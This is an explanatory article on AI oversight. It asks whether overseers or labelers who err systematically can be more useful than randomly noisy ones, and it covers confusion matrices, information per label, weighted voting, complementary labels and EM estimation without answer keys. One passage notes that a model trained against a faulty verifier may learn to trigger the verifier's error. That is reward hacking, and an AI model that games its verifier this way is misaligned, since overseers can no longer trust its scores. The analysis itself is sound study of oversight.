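# Systematically wrong overseers compared with randomly noisy ones

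## The claim and the kinds of error it compares

An overseer is any person, program or model whose judgments are used to train or check an AI system. For example, a contractor may label the photographs from which an image classifier learns, or a program may check whether a model's code passes its tests. The developer then trains the model to match those judgments or to score well by them. All overseers make mistakes, and one view holds that the pattern of the mistakes can matter more than their number, because someone who knows how an overseer regularly goes wrong can correct for it, which is impossible when the mistakes are random. This view competes with the natural practice of ranking overseers by how many mistakes they make, which puts one who is wrong nine times in ten far below one who is wrong half the time.

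### A truth-teller, a liar and a coin-flipper

Suppose a traveller at a fork asks three people whether the left-hand road leads to town. One always tells the truth, one always lies, and one answers by tossing a coin. If the traveller knows which is which, the liar is as useful as the truth-teller, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer and the traveller can reverse whatever the liar says. The coin-tosser is right half the time, far more often than the liar, but the coin-tosser's answer gives no information because it is equally likely to be yes whether or not the road leads to town. Knowing that he tosses a coin doesn't help, because reversing his answer gives one that is just as random.

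The liar's answer to a plain question is useful only if the traveller knows that he is a liar. If the traveller cannot tell him from the truth-teller, a "yes" could mean either thing. The logician Raymond Smullyan built a family of puzzles on this difficulty, set on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The traveller can get around it by asking, "If I asked you whether the left-hand road leads to town, would you say yes?" If the road does lead there, a knight says yes. A knave would have answered no to the plain question, so he lies about that and also says yes. Because the knave's two lies cancel, the traveller learns the way without needing to know which of the two he has asked.

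In 1996 the philosopher George Boolos published a harder version with a third character. Three gods called True, False and Random stand in an unknown order, and the solver must identify them with three yes-or-no questions. The gods reply "da" or "ja", and the solver does not know which word means yes. *A simple solution to the hardest logic puzzle ever* (Rabern and Rabern, 2008) solves a version in which Random picks his word by tossing a coin. The solver uses the first question to find a god who is not Random, asking god B, "If I asked you whether A is Random, would you say ja?" If B replies "ja", then either B or A is Random, so C is not. If B replies "da", then either B is Random or A is not Random, so A is not Random in either case. The solver asks the other two questions of the god now known not to be Random, and the method is the same whether that god is True or False.

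In Boolos's own version, the coin decides whether Random speaks truly or falsely, not which word he says. Rabern and Rabern point out that this Random is not very random, because once the coin has landed he is either a truth-teller or a liar. The solver can get the truth from him every time by asking what he would say "in your current mental state". On a plain question the two versions of Random look alike, since each is right half the time, but only Boolos's has an underlying regularity that the right question can exploit.

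Unlike most people who are wrong, however, False knows the truth about everything. *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence*, a page by Zack_M_Davis on the forum LessWrong, points out that you can't reach the truth simply by negating the conclusions of faulty reasoning. A person who is wrong on every yes-or-no question must have got the right answers from somewhere. This need not involve malice. A careful examiner who has swapped the "pass" and "fail" columns on a form hands in the same marks as a constant liar.

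### Describing how a labeler errs

An overseer who gives an answer for each item in a set is a labeler, and each answer is a label. Suppose a labeler marks student essays as pass or fail, and every essay has a correct mark. To find out how the labeler errs, an administrator can mix in essays whose correct marks, called gold labels, are already certain. Crowdsourcing companies, which give small tasks to large numbers of online workers, use the same method. According to Raykar and Yu, in *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks*, CrowdFlower mixed items with known labels into its jobs to filter out bad workers.

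A confusion matrix is a table with one row for each true answer, and each row gives the probability of every answer the labeler may give. When only two answers are possible, sensitivity and specificity determine the whole table. Sensitivity is the share of truly positive items that the labeler marks positive, here the share of good essays that pass. Specificity is the share of truly negative items that the labeler marks negative, here the share of bad essays that fail. The table below gives both for five imaginary markers, along with the share of essays each would mark correctly in a batch of 100 where 80 deserve to pass.

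| Marker | Sensitivity | Specificity | Marks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reverses every mark | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Passes every essay | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Fails three in ten good essays, and every bad one | 70% | 100% | 76% |

The marker who passes everything is right more often than the strict marker in the last row. But you can't learn anything about an essay from a pass that every essay gets, while a pass from the strict marker guarantees that the essay is good. The marker who passes everything is right 80 percent of the time only because 80 of the 100 essays are good. If only 20 were good, the same marker would be right 20 percent of the time.

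Raykar and Yu define a spammer as a labeler whose answers have the same probabilities whatever the truth is, so the rows of the labeler's confusion matrix are identical. A marker who tosses a coin meets this definition, and so does one who passes everything. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) reports that researchers disagree about whether spammers answer too randomly or too rigidly. The distinction doesn't matter for recovering the correct marks, because neither kind of answer varies with the truth. A marker who reverses everything is not a spammer under this definition. Raykar and Yu treat such a person as a good annotator whose labels need flipping, provided that someone detects the reversal.

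### Four kinds of error

Random error is a mistake made by chance at a fixed rate, unrelated to the item. For example, a marker might accidentally tick the wrong box on one essay in ten, regardless of the essay's quality or length. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026), a survey of the mathematical theory, describes the standard model, in which each label flips independently with the same probability, below one half. Labels with modest random error are still useful. They become worthless only when the error rate reaches one half, because they are then no more informative than coin tosses.

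The rate of class-dependent error depends only on the true answer. The strict marker in the table is an example, provided the good essays that fail are a random selection of all the good essays. Two error rates describe such a marker completely, one for good essays and one for bad. Diochnos notes that theorists usually require the two rates to add up to less than one, though either alone may be one half or more. The strict marker's rates add up to 0.3, while those of the coin-tosser and of the marker who passes everything add up to exactly one. The constant liar's add up to two, which puts him outside the usual condition. He is the extreme case of an inverted labeler, who is wrong more often than chance on yes-or-no questions, so that reversing the answers helps.

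Item-dependent error is error that an observer could predict from features of the item or response, such as its length or a keyword. A marker might fail every essay under 1,000 words and mark all the longer ones correctly. If three in ten of the good essays are short, this marker has a sensitivity of 70 percent and a specificity of 100 percent, the same as the strict marker. Their confusion matrices are identical, although the strict marker's mistakes are scattered among the good essays and this marker's all fall on the short ones. Diochnos gives a less rigid example, in which human experts more often misclassify items close to the boundary between two classes because those items are harder to tell apart. In essay marking, these would be the essays that only just deserve to pass or fail.

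Adversarial error is error chosen by someone who wants the result to be wrong. A marker with a grudge against the school might alter only the borderline marks, where a wrong one looks like an honest slip. *Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (2021) simulated something close to this on pictures of digits, using ten artificial labelers, seven acting in good faith and three adversarial. Each adversary gave the label it rated second most likely to be true, so the false labels tended to coincide with mistakes the good-faith labelers were making anyway. Adversaries can also work together, and *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a survey of methods for combining many workers' answers, warns that this harms methods that assume workers err independently.

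Unlike the others, this last category is defined by purpose rather than by the pattern of errors. A saboteur who reversed every mark would produce class-dependent error, which would be easy to correct once noticed, so a competent saboteur has good reason to do something else. The literature uses "malicious" both for simple reversal and for other strategies. Raykar and Yu call annotators malicious if they flip the labels, while in Diochnos malicious noise comes from an adversary who decides at each opportunity whether to corrupt a label.

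### Two meanings of "systematic"

People who argue over whether systematic errors are better or worse than random ones often have different errors in mind. The vocabulary of the metrology committee JCGM defines systematic error broadly, as the component of measurement error that "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner" when someone repeats a measurement. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high has a systematic error, and so does one that reads higher as the room gets warmer. The same entry adds that a correction can compensate for a known systematic error, but that the error and its causes may be unknown.

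Crowdsourcing research has tended to study errors that are consistent, like those of a scale that is always two kilograms off. In *Quality Management on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, Ipeirotis, Provost and Wang (2010) set out to separate a worker's bias from the worker's remaining error. The bias is a tendency to mislabel items in a way that depends on their true class, which a confusion matrix can record. If "systematic" refers to this kind of error, it is reasonable to think that systematic errors are harmless, because they can be corrected once they are known.

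*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) draws the line between random and systematic error differently. It studies reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs. Verifiers are the programs or models that score answers as right or wrong during this training. The paper calls a verifier's error random if it is independent of the question and the output once the true verdict is fixed, and systematic if it is a function of the question and the output. For example, a verifier that accepts any answer containing a certain keyword makes systematic errors. In the terms used above, the paper's systematic errors are item-dependent, and its random errors include the class-dependent ones. Because the true answer alone determines what the constant liar says, his errors count as random under this definition, though ordinary usage would call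 them systematic.

Related terms have the same problem. Some surveys borrow a scheme from the study of missing data and sort label errors by whether they occur at random or "not at random". Diochnos reserves "not at random" for adversarial errors, and remarks that an earlier and widely used taxonomy by Frénay and Verleysen also includes chance errors in that category if their rate depends on features of the item.

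The distinction matters in practice because correcting the two kinds of error requires different knowledge. For a class-dependent error on yes-or-no questions, it is enough to know the error rate when the correct answer is yes and the rate when it is no. Correcting an item-dependent error requires knowing which feature of the item matters and what effect it has, and there is no obvious limit to the possible features.

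### The argument in four premises

The case for preferring a regularly wrong overseer to a randomly wrong one rests on these steps:

1. An overseer's worth lies in how much someone can learn about the truth from the answers, not in how often the answers are right.
2. A regular error keeps that information, and a random error destroys it.
3. Someone can find out what the regularity is and which way it runs.
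4. Whoever uses the labels corrects the error instead of learning it.

If all four conditions hold, an overseer who makes systematic errors can be more useful than one who makes random errors, even if the systematic errors are more frequent.

The comparison between the strict marker and the one who passes everything is an example of the first premise, which needs a measure of information to be exact. The second premise uses the word "regular", which is ambiguous in the same way as "systematic". This premise is easiest to accept for the examiner who swapped the columns, because the form still contains every correct mark. It is harder to accept for the marker who fails short essays, because good and bad short essays get the same mark, and reversing the marks would not distinguish them.

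The third premise concerns the traveller's problem at the fork, which is not knowing whether the guide is a liar. An administrator with gold labels can solve it by checking the overseer's labels against them. Without gold labels, a common approach is to assume that the overseer is not a liar, as theorists do when they require the two error rates to add up to less than one.

The fourth premise is about what happens after the discovery, or without it. A developer who trains a grading model on uncorrected marks from the marker who judges by length should expect the model to fail short essays. A model rewarded by a faulty verifier may go further and learn to produce whatever triggers the error, such as the keyword in the example from Egashira and colleagues.

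## How much a wrong answer tells about the right one

If an overseer's worth lies in what someone can learn from its answers, that worth can be measured in bits, the unit used in information theory. One bit is what a person learns from a fully reliable answer to a yes-or-no question when yes and no were equally likely beforehand. A less reliable answer leaves some uncertainty, and the information it provides is the amount it removes.

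### Bits per label

Take a question on which yes and no are equally likely, and a labeler who is right with probability p whichever is true. The uncertainty that remains after the label arrives is the binary entropy of p:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The entropy H(p) is zero when p is 0 or 1, because the label then determines the right answer, and it peaks at one bit when p is one half. Each label therefore gives 1 − H(p) bits of information. This value is the same for p and 1 − p, so a labeler who is right 10 percent of the time provides as much information as one who is right 90 percent of the time.

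| Accuracy (p) | Bits per label | (2p − 1)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0% or 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| 25% or 75% | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 40% or 60% | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

A label from someone who is right 10 percent of the time carries about eighteen times as much information as a label from someone who is right 60 percent of the time. Reversing the first person's answers gives 90 percent accuracy. Reaching that accuracy by majority vote takes about forty labelers who are each right 60 percent of the time, even if their errors are independent.

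The last column of the table, (2p − 1)², approximates the information in an answer, overstating it by at most about 40 percent. The margin, 2p − 1, is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. Halving it removes roughly three quarters of the information, which is why labelers slightly better than chance provide so little. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (Karger, Oh and Shah, 2011) shows that the number of workers who must answer each question to reach a target error rate grows in proportion to 1/q, where q is the average of (2p − 1)² over the crowd. By this rule, a crowd that is right 60 percent of the time needs sixteen times as many answers per question as one that is right 90 percent of the time.

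A crowd that is always wrong would have a perfect q of 1. Karger and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that workers are right more than half the time on average. Their method has no known answers to check against, so without this assumption it could not correct for a crowd that is usually wrong.

These figures apply to someone who knows p and acts on it. A developer who takes the labels at face value gets 60 correct labels per hundred from one labeler and 10 from the other, and should prefer the more accurate one. The premise therefore holds only for users who can correct the labels.

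### Youden's index

Few labelers are equally good at recognizing positive and negative items. Youden's index, written J, allows for this:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Youden's J is the share of positive items that the labeler marks positive, minus the share of negative items that the labeler marks positive. A perfect labeler has a J of 1, and a labeler who is always wrong has a J of −1. J is 0 if the labeler is equally likely to mark positive and negative items as positive. If the labeler is right with probability p on both kinds of item, J is 2p − 1.

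Raykar and Yu rank annotators by a score equal to J squared. Squaring removes the sign, so an inverted labeler, whose J is negative, ranks as high as a labeler with a positive J of the same size. The marker who passes every essay has a J of 0 and a score of 0. The strict marker, who fails three in ten good essays and every bad one, has a J of 0.7 and a score of 0.49. By coincidence, each of the strict marker's labels also carries about 0.49 bits of information when good and bad essays are equally common. Unlike accuracy, J stays the same if the proportion of good essays changes.

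To compare the two rankings, Raykar and Yu simulated 30 annotators labeling 500 yes-or-no items. Ten annotators were good, ten were spammers and ten flipped their labels. Ranking by accuracy put the flippers at the bottom, below the spammers, while ranking by J squared put the spammers at the bottom. They also found a flipper among 39 real workers who labeled 108 photographs as showing one of two blue birds, the Indigo Bunting or the Blue Grosbeak. This person ranked last on accuracy but in the middle on J squared, because the estimated error rates indicated that they were telling the birds apart but swapping the labels. Someone who had confused the two names would produce this pattern. One case among 39 people shows that inverted labelers exist but is not enough to show that they are common.

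### How much weight a vote deserves

Bayes' rule, which governs how evidence should change a probability, gives the best way to combine several labelers. Suppose again that yes and no are equally likely, so the odds start at one to one. A labeler with accuracy p says yes with probability p if the true answer is yes, and with probability 1 − p if it is no. Hearing yes therefore multiplies the odds in favor of yes by p/(1 − p), and hearing no divides them by the same number. If the labelers err independently, their factors multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which each labeler's vote has the weight

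log (p/(1 − p))

with a plus sign for a yes and a minus sign for a no. A positive total means that yes is more likely. Karger and colleagues note that a weighted sum of this kind gives the maximum likelihood answer for anyone who knows how reliable each worker is.

In natural logarithms, the weight is about 2.2 for a labeler who is right 90 percent of the time, 0.4 at 60 percent, 0 at 50 percent and −2.2 at 10 percent. The method needs no separate rule for labelers who are usually wrong, because a negative weight reverses their votes. At 0 percent the weight is negative and infinite, so a single answer from a labeler who is always wrong settles the question.

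Treating a usually wrong labeler's answer as evidence for the opposite can overturn a unanimous vote. Suppose two labelers with 60 percent accuracy and one with 10 percent accuracy all say yes. The first two each multiply the odds of yes by 1.5, and the third divides them by 9, so even odds become one to four. The probability that the correct answer is no is therefore 80 percent.

If a labeler's sensitivity and specificity differ, its yes and no answers should carry different weights. A pass from the strict marker proves the essay is good, while a fail only multiplies the odds that it is good by 0.3. In a batch where 80 of 100 essays are good, a fail lowers those odds from 4 to 1 to 1.2 to 1, so the essay is still slightly more likely to be good than bad.

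A labeler who always says yes, like the marker who passes every essay, provides zero bits of information about the right answer, because each vote multiplies the odds by one. This is true even though the labeler is completely consistent and predictable, with error rates that depend only on the true answer. The claim that regular errors preserve information is therefore false in general, and it needs a condition on the kind of regularity.

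### More than two possible answers

Lying labelers look more informative on yes-or-no questions than on questions with more answers, because ruling out one of two answers leaves only the other. When there are K equally likely answers, a perfect label gives log₂ K bits of information, or 2 bits if K is 4. The next table compares six imaginary labelers on four-way questions. Its last column gives Raykar and Yu's version of the score for more than two categories, which measures how far apart the rows of the confusion matrix are.

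| Labeler | Accuracy | Bits per label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 2 | 1 |
| Always says B for A, C for B, D for C and A for D | 0% | 2 | 1 |
| Always wrong, choosing among the wrong answers at random | 0% | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Right 40% of the time, with errors spread evenly | 40% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Guesses at random | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Always says A | 25% | 0 | 0 |

Two of these labelers are never right, but one gives nearly five times as much information as the other. The labeler who swaps answers by a fixed rule loses no information, because anyone who knows the rule can reverse it to recover the right answer. The labeler who picks a wrong answer at random only rules out one option in four. With K equally likely answers, ruling one out reduces the uncertainty from log₂ K to log₂ (K − 1) bits, a gain of log₂ (K/(K − 1)) bits. A labeler who is always wrong can't give less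 information than this, because every label rules out at least the answer it names.

On four-way questions, a labeler whose errors are evenly spread has to be right about 61 percent of the time to be as informative as this minimum, which comes from a labeler who is never right. The minimum shrinks quickly as the number of options grows, and with ten possible answers it is only 0.15 of the 3.32 bits needed to identify the right one.

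Intermediate cases are probably more realistic than either extreme. If the always-wrong labeler follows the swapping rule 80 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of the two remaining wrong answers, each label provides about 1.08 bits of information. The more unevenly the labeler chooses among wrong answers, the more someone who knows the pattern can learn from each label.

### Labels that name a wrong answer

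Machine learning researchers collect labels of this kind on purpose. *Learning from Complementary Labels* (Ishida, Niu and colleagues, 2017) defines a complementary label as one that names a class the item does not belong to. The researchers wanted labels that were quicker to collect. Answering "does this belong to class 7?" takes less time than picking the right class from a long list, and a no gives a complementary label. If every wrong class is equally likely to come up, these labels are statistically the same as those of the labeler who is always wrong at random.

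The training method penalizes a model for choosing the class that the label rules out. Multiplying this penalty by K − 1 and adding a constant makes it equal, on average, to the penalty the model would have received with true labels. The 2017 method worked only for certain penalty formulas. *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models* (Ishida, Niu and colleagues, 2018) removed this restriction.

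In experiments, as in the arithmetic, a wrong answer is less informative when there are more options. Ishida and colleagues trained a simple linear model using only complementary labels, which name a class the image does not belong to. It reached about 95 percent accuracy at telling apart three handwritten digits, but only about 57 percent with all ten. On another dataset with ten digits, they trained one model on 72 true labels per class and another on about nine times as many complementary labels. The model trained on true labels was right 62 percent of the time, the model trained on complementary labels was right 41 percent of the time, and a model trained on both sets was right 67 percent of the time.

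They chose that ratio because they reasoned that K − 1 complementary labels correspond to one true label. The correspondence is exact when the labels rule out nine different classes for the same item. Nine labels on nine separate items carry only about 1.4 bits in total, compared with 3.3 for one true label, which may partly explain why the larger set did worse.

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) applies the idea to questions too broad for any single expert. A cardiologist may not be able to name a patient's disease but can still say that it isn't a heart condition. In the procedure, each option belongs to one specialist, and a randomly chosen specialist says whether their own option is correct. Because the choice is random, every wrong option is equally likely to be the one excluded.

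These answers are enough to estimate how often an AI model is right, without anyone knowing the correct answer to the questions concerned. Let A be the model's accuracy. A correct answer never coincides with the excluded option, and a wrong one avoids it with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1). If q now stands for the share of questions on which the model avoids the excluded option, then

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

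With four options, a model that avoids the excluded one 90 percent of the time is right on 70 percent of the questions. This estimate of accuracy is correct on average but noisier than one from true labels. Matching the precision of one true label takes 1 + (K − 2)/A complementary labels, where K is the number of options and A is the model's accuracy, or about four in this example. In one of Yin and colleagues' tests, the model sorted Japanese financial reports into 16 industries and was right only about a fifth of the time, so matching one true label would take about 70 complementary ones.

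On a set of medical exam questions, 300 complementary labels gave an average estimate of 92.67 percent over three runs, while the full answer key gave 92.66 percent. On the broader MMLU-Pro benchmark, the average was also close, 77 percent against 78, but single-run estimates had a standard deviation of more than 12 points. Yin and colleagues generated the labels from the benchmarks' answer keys, so the tests confirm the formula but don't measure how reliably real specialists can exclude an option.

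Real annotators may also favor some wrong answers over others. *Learning with Biased Complementary Labels* (2017) studies people who choose which class to rule out based partly on the item and partly on their own experience. A developer can adjust the training penalty to account for this bias, but needs to know the probability of each choice for each true class. In some settings, the resulting models did almost as well as models trained on true labels, which fits the calculation for the lopsided labeler.

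### A strict executive and a lazy worker

In *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk*, Ipeirotis describes a website-rating project for AdSafe, a company serving advertisers who did not want their brands on unsuitable pages. Raters sorted sites into G (general audience), P (parental guidance), R (restricted) and X (pornography). In his example, 85 percent of sites are truly G and 5 percent are in each of the other classes.

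One worker on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace rated almost everything G, including more than 99 percent of the X sites. A worker who rates every site G has an error rate of only 15 percent. AdSafe's chief executive was much too strict. He rated 80 percent of G sites as P and all P sites as R but got the R and X sites right, for an error rate of 73 percent.

Ipeirotis reverses the errors before counting them. When the executive rates a site P, it is certainly G, because he gives a P only to G sites. His G and X ratings also identify the true rating with certainty. Only an R is ambiguous, since it is equally likely to mean P or R. Translating the ratings this way leaves mistakes on about 5 percent of sites. With these proportions of sites, a site's true rating carries 0.85 bits of information. The executive's rating provides 0.75 of those bits, and the lazy worker's provides none.

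This is what Ipeirotis and colleagues mean by separating "recoverable" biases from the "unrecoverable" error rate. Their quality score replaces each label with the probabilities of the true classes given that label, then compares the expected loss from mistakes under those probabilities with the expected loss for a spammer. If all mistakes have equal weight, the executive scores about 0.81 out of 1 and the worker who always says G scores 0. The method also allows unequal weights, so that passing a pornographic site as suitable for children can count for more than the opposite mistake. Raykar and Yu acknowledge this as an advantage over their own score. Counting bits also lacks this flexibility, because a bit has the same value whichever mistake it prevents.

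### Which regular errors keep information

Ratings lose information when different true answers can receive the same label, even if the rater is consistent. The executive rated G sites inconsistently, calling some G and others P, but this lost no information because only G sites received those labels. He rated P sites consistently, but he gave them the same label as R sites, so his ratings can't distinguish the two.

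When error rates depend only on the true answer, the labels keep some information about that answer unless all rows of the confusion matrix are the same. On yes-or-no questions, the rows are the same when J is zero. The labels keep all the information only if no label can come from two different true answers. A fixed swap of answers meets this condition, as does always giving the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question.

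If the errors also depend on a feature of the item, the same conditions apply separately to each group of items that share the feature. Suppose half of the good essays and half of the bad ones are short, and a marker reverses the marks of the short essays but marks the long ones correctly. J is zero over the whole batch, so an administrator who ignores length learns no more from these marks than from the coin-tosser's. An administrator who knows the rule can recover every correct mark, because J is 1 among the long essays and −1 among the short ones. For the marker who fails every short essay, J is zero among the short ones, so an administrator who knows the rule can only ignore those marks.

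## Finding an inverted labeler without knowing the answers

The argument's third premise is that someone can find out the direction of an overseer's errors. The obvious way is to use gold labels, but they cost money, and for some questions nobody has them. Comparing labelers with one another is a partial substitute. A labeler who answers by coin toss agrees with each colleague about half the time, while one who reverses the right answers disagrees with competent colleagues much more than half the time.

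### The Dawid-Skene model

The standard way to learn from such comparisons comes from medical records. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, considered several clinicians who classify the same patients when the true classification is unavailable. Their model gives each item one hidden true answer and each labeler a confusion matrix that applies to every item. It also assumes that labelers err independently given the true answer, so once that answer is fixed, one labeler's answer doesn't help predict another's. Two clinicians who learned the same wrong rule would break this assumption, because their mistakes would coincide.

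For yes-or-no questions, *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) describes two simpler versions. The two-coin model gives each labeler a sensitivity and a specificity. The one-coin model sets the two equal, so a single accuracy describes each labeler.

The administrator starts without the true answers, which are needed to count each labeler's errors, and without the error rates, which are needed to weight the votes and work out the answers. Expectation-maximization, or EM, handles this by guessing one and using it to improve the other. *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Raykar and Yu, 2012) gives the steps for yes-or-no questions. Let μ be the current estimate of the probability that an item's true answer is yes.

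1. Set μ for each item to the share of labelers who said yes.
2. Estimate each labeler's error rates as if μ were correct. The sensitivity is the sum of μ over the items that the labeler marked yes, divided by the sum of μ over all the items that the labeler marked. The specificity is the same calculation with 1 − μ in place of μ and no in place of yes. The average of μ estimates π, the share of items whose true answer is yes.
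3. Update μ for each item with Bayes' rule, μ = πA / (πA + (1 − π)B). Here A is the probability of the labels the item received if the true answer is yes, found by multiplying together the sensitivity of each labeler who said yes and one minus the sensitivity of each who said no. B is the corresponding probability if the true answer is no.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

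These steps allow a labeler's estimated accuracy to fall below one half. Raykar and Yu point out that EM can therefore detect an inverted labeler and flip the labels back without gold labels.

EM can miss the estimates that make the observed labels most probable, although Dawid and Skene call it a "slow but sure" way to find them. According to the 2018 survey, EM finds a local optimum, meaning a set of estimates that no small change would improve, but a better set may exist. Karger and colleagues warn that the result depends heavily on the starting guess.

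### Three workers and no answer key

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal answer the same long list of yes-or-no questions, and the correct answer is yes for half of them. Ana and Ben are each right 80 percent of the time, and Cal is right 10 percent of the time. They err independently, and each is equally accurate whether the correct answer is yes or no. The administrator sees only their answers.

Two workers agree when both are right or both are wrong. Ana and Ben therefore agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of the questions. Cal agrees with each of them on 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 26 percent. Chance agreement would be 50 percent, so Cal's answers are clearly related to the others'. A hundred questions would be enough to notice this, because the standard error of a 26 percent agreement rate would be about 4 points.

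To recover the accuracies, take each worker's margin, 2p − 1, as a measure of reliability, which is negative for an inverted worker. For any two workers, the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements equals the product of their reliabilities:

- Ana and Ben: 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36
- Ana and Cal: 0.26 − 0.74 = −0.48
- Ben and Cal: 0.26 − 0.74 = −0.48

Multiplying Cal's two figures and dividing by the figure for Ana and Ben leaves only the square of Cal's reliability, (−0.48 × −0.48) / 0.36 = 0.64, so his reliability is 0.8 or −0.8. The same calculation gives 0.36 for the square of Ana's reliability and of Ben's, so theirs are 0.6 or −0.6. Ana and Ben mostly agree, so their signs match, and Cal mostly disagrees with them, so his sign is the opposite. The two remaining solutions are that Ana and Ben are each right 80 percent of the time and Cal 10 percent, or that Ana and Ben are each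 right 20 percent of the time and Cal 90 percent.

EM reaches the first solution if it starts from the majority's answers. Cal matches the majority on 42 percent of the questions, so EM first estimates his accuracy at 42 percent. The next four rounds lower the estimate to 24, 17, 14 and 13 percent, and it eventually settles at 10. The estimates for Ana and Ben start at 84 percent and settle at 80. If EM started from the reverse of the majority's answers, it would settle just as firmly on 20 percent for Ana and Ben and 90 percent for Cal.

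The next table shows how useful Cal's answers are to an administrator who has the correct solution, and what would happen if someone else replaced Cal.

| Worker alongside Ana and Ben | Accuracy of a plain majority vote | Accuracy of the best weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| Cal, right 10% of the time | 67.2% | 92.8% |
| A coin-tosser | 80% | 80% |
| Someone right 90% of the time | 92.8% | 92.8% |

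A plain majority vote that includes Cal is less accurate than Ana alone. After reversing Cal's answers, the administrator effectively has a worker who is 90 percent accurate and gets 92.8 percent of the questions right. Dropping Cal as unreliable would leave Ana and Ben, who can reach only 80 percent together because nothing breaks the tie when they disagree. Adding a coin-tosser to break ties at random would not improve this.

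The coin-tosser also makes it harder to judge the others. He agrees with Ana half the time and with Ben half the time, so two of the three products are zero, and the administrator learns only that Ana's and Ben's reliabilities multiply to 0.36. Both could be right 80 percent of the time, or one could always be right and the other right 68 percent of the time. Because Cal errs regularly, his agreement rates with Ana and Ben let the administrator work out their reliabilities as well as his.

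Dalvi, Dasgupta and colleagues (2013), in *Aggregating Crowdsourced Binary Ratings*, extend this calculation to large crowds in which each person answers only some of the questions. For every pair of people, they subtract disagreements from agreements and adjust for the number of questions both answered. They then look for the set of reliabilities whose pairwise products best match these values.

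### Two explanations for the same answers

The two solutions for Ana, Ben and Cal are an example of sign ambiguity. If every true answer and every worker's reliability are reversed together, the probability of each observed answer stays the same. Karger and colleagues point out that no method can use the answers alone to tell which explanation is right. More questions or more workers would not help. An administrator who picked the wrong explanation for the three workers would be right 7.2 percent of the time instead of 92.8 percent.

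One way to choose between the explanations is to assume, as Karger and colleagues do, that workers are better than chance on average. Ana, Ben and Cal have an average accuracy of 57 percent under one explanation and 43 percent under the other, so this assumption favors the first. The assumption can fail even when most workers are better than chance. If Ana and Ben were right 60 percent of the time and Cal 5 percent, the average would be 42 percent, and the assumption would lead to the wrong explanation. A single strongly inverted worker can pull the average below chance only in a small crowd.

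Karger and colleagues also offer a different justification, defining the correct answer as whatever most of the crowd would say. Workers are then better than chance on average by definition. This is reasonable when the question is about the crowd's own opinion, such as whether people find a picture unsuitable for children. On a question of fact, it would count a wrong answer as correct whenever most of the crowd would give it.

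Another solution is to find one trustworthy person. *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Ghosh, Kale and McAfee, 2011) studies websites where visitors vote posts up or down and the site wants to identify spam and abuse. It shows that a site with no knowledge of its raters can't do better than guessing, but that knowing one rater who is right more than half the time is enough, even if the site doesn't know how much more. The algorithm first divides the posts into the two groups that best explain the pattern of votes, without deciding which group is good. It then labels the groups, and swaps the labels if the trusted rater's votes mostly disagree with them. This works even if most of the other raters are inverted.

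Both solutions depend on the labelers' work overlapping. Dalvi and colleagues imagine one group of users who are always right and another who are always wrong, with each group rating different items. One further user rates everything at random. Users within each group always agree, and the random user agrees with each of them half the time. The agreement rates would be identical if both groups were always right. Whether a group is right or wrong therefore has to be determined separately for each group, and a trusted member of one gives no information about the other.

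### How many gold labels settle the direction

Gold labels can show whether a worker is inverted without any assumption about the crowd. Suppose an administrator knows that a worker's accuracy is either 10 or 90 percent and checks some of the worker's answers against gold labels. If fewer than half are right, the administrator decides that the worker is inverted. The number of checks needed depends on how far the worker's accuracy is from chance.

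| Possible accuracies | Gold labels for at most a 5% risk of choosing wrongly | Gold labels for at most a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or 90% | 3 | 5 |
| 45% or 55% | about 270 | about 540 |

For the worker who is far from chance, a single gold label is enough to tell correctly, nine times in ten, whether the worker is inverted. The worker who is close to chance needs roughly a hundred times as many gold labels, and distinguishing a worker with 45 percent accuracy from a coin-tosser, at the same 1 percent risk, takes over 2,000. The premise that someone can find the direction of an error is therefore easy to meet for strongly inverted labelers but requires many gold labels for weakly inverted ones. Collecting that many is often not worthwhile, because a label from a worker with 45 percent accuracy carries less than a hundredth of a bit of information.

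Comparing labelers with each other greatly reduces the number of gold labels a crowd needs. Once the agreement figures show that Cal tends to disagree with Ana and Ben, the administrator only has to find out whether Cal is inverted or Ana and Ben are. The combined answers are right either 92.8 or 7.2 percent of the time, and checking them against three gold labels shows which, with a 1.5 percent risk of error. Even with a thousand workers, the administrator would have only one such choice to make, provided the workers answered overlapping questions.

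But the comparison has to succeed first, and that is much harder with weak workers. Two people who are each right 55 percent of the time agree on 50.5 percent of the questions. They would need to answer about 40,000 of the same questions for that rate to be two standard errors above 50 percent. With only a few such workers, it is cheaper to test each one on gold labels.

A trusted rater is less efficient than an answer key because the rater makes mistakes too. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, in a large enough crowd, the risk of choosing the wrong direction stays below 1 percent if the trusted rater votes on about 70 posts and is right 90 percent of the time. If the rater is right 55 percent of the time, their formula requires about 4,200 posts. These figures are upper limits, and their method did well in simulations with less data than the theory requires. The votes cost less than gold labels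 because nobody has to establish the right answer for any post.

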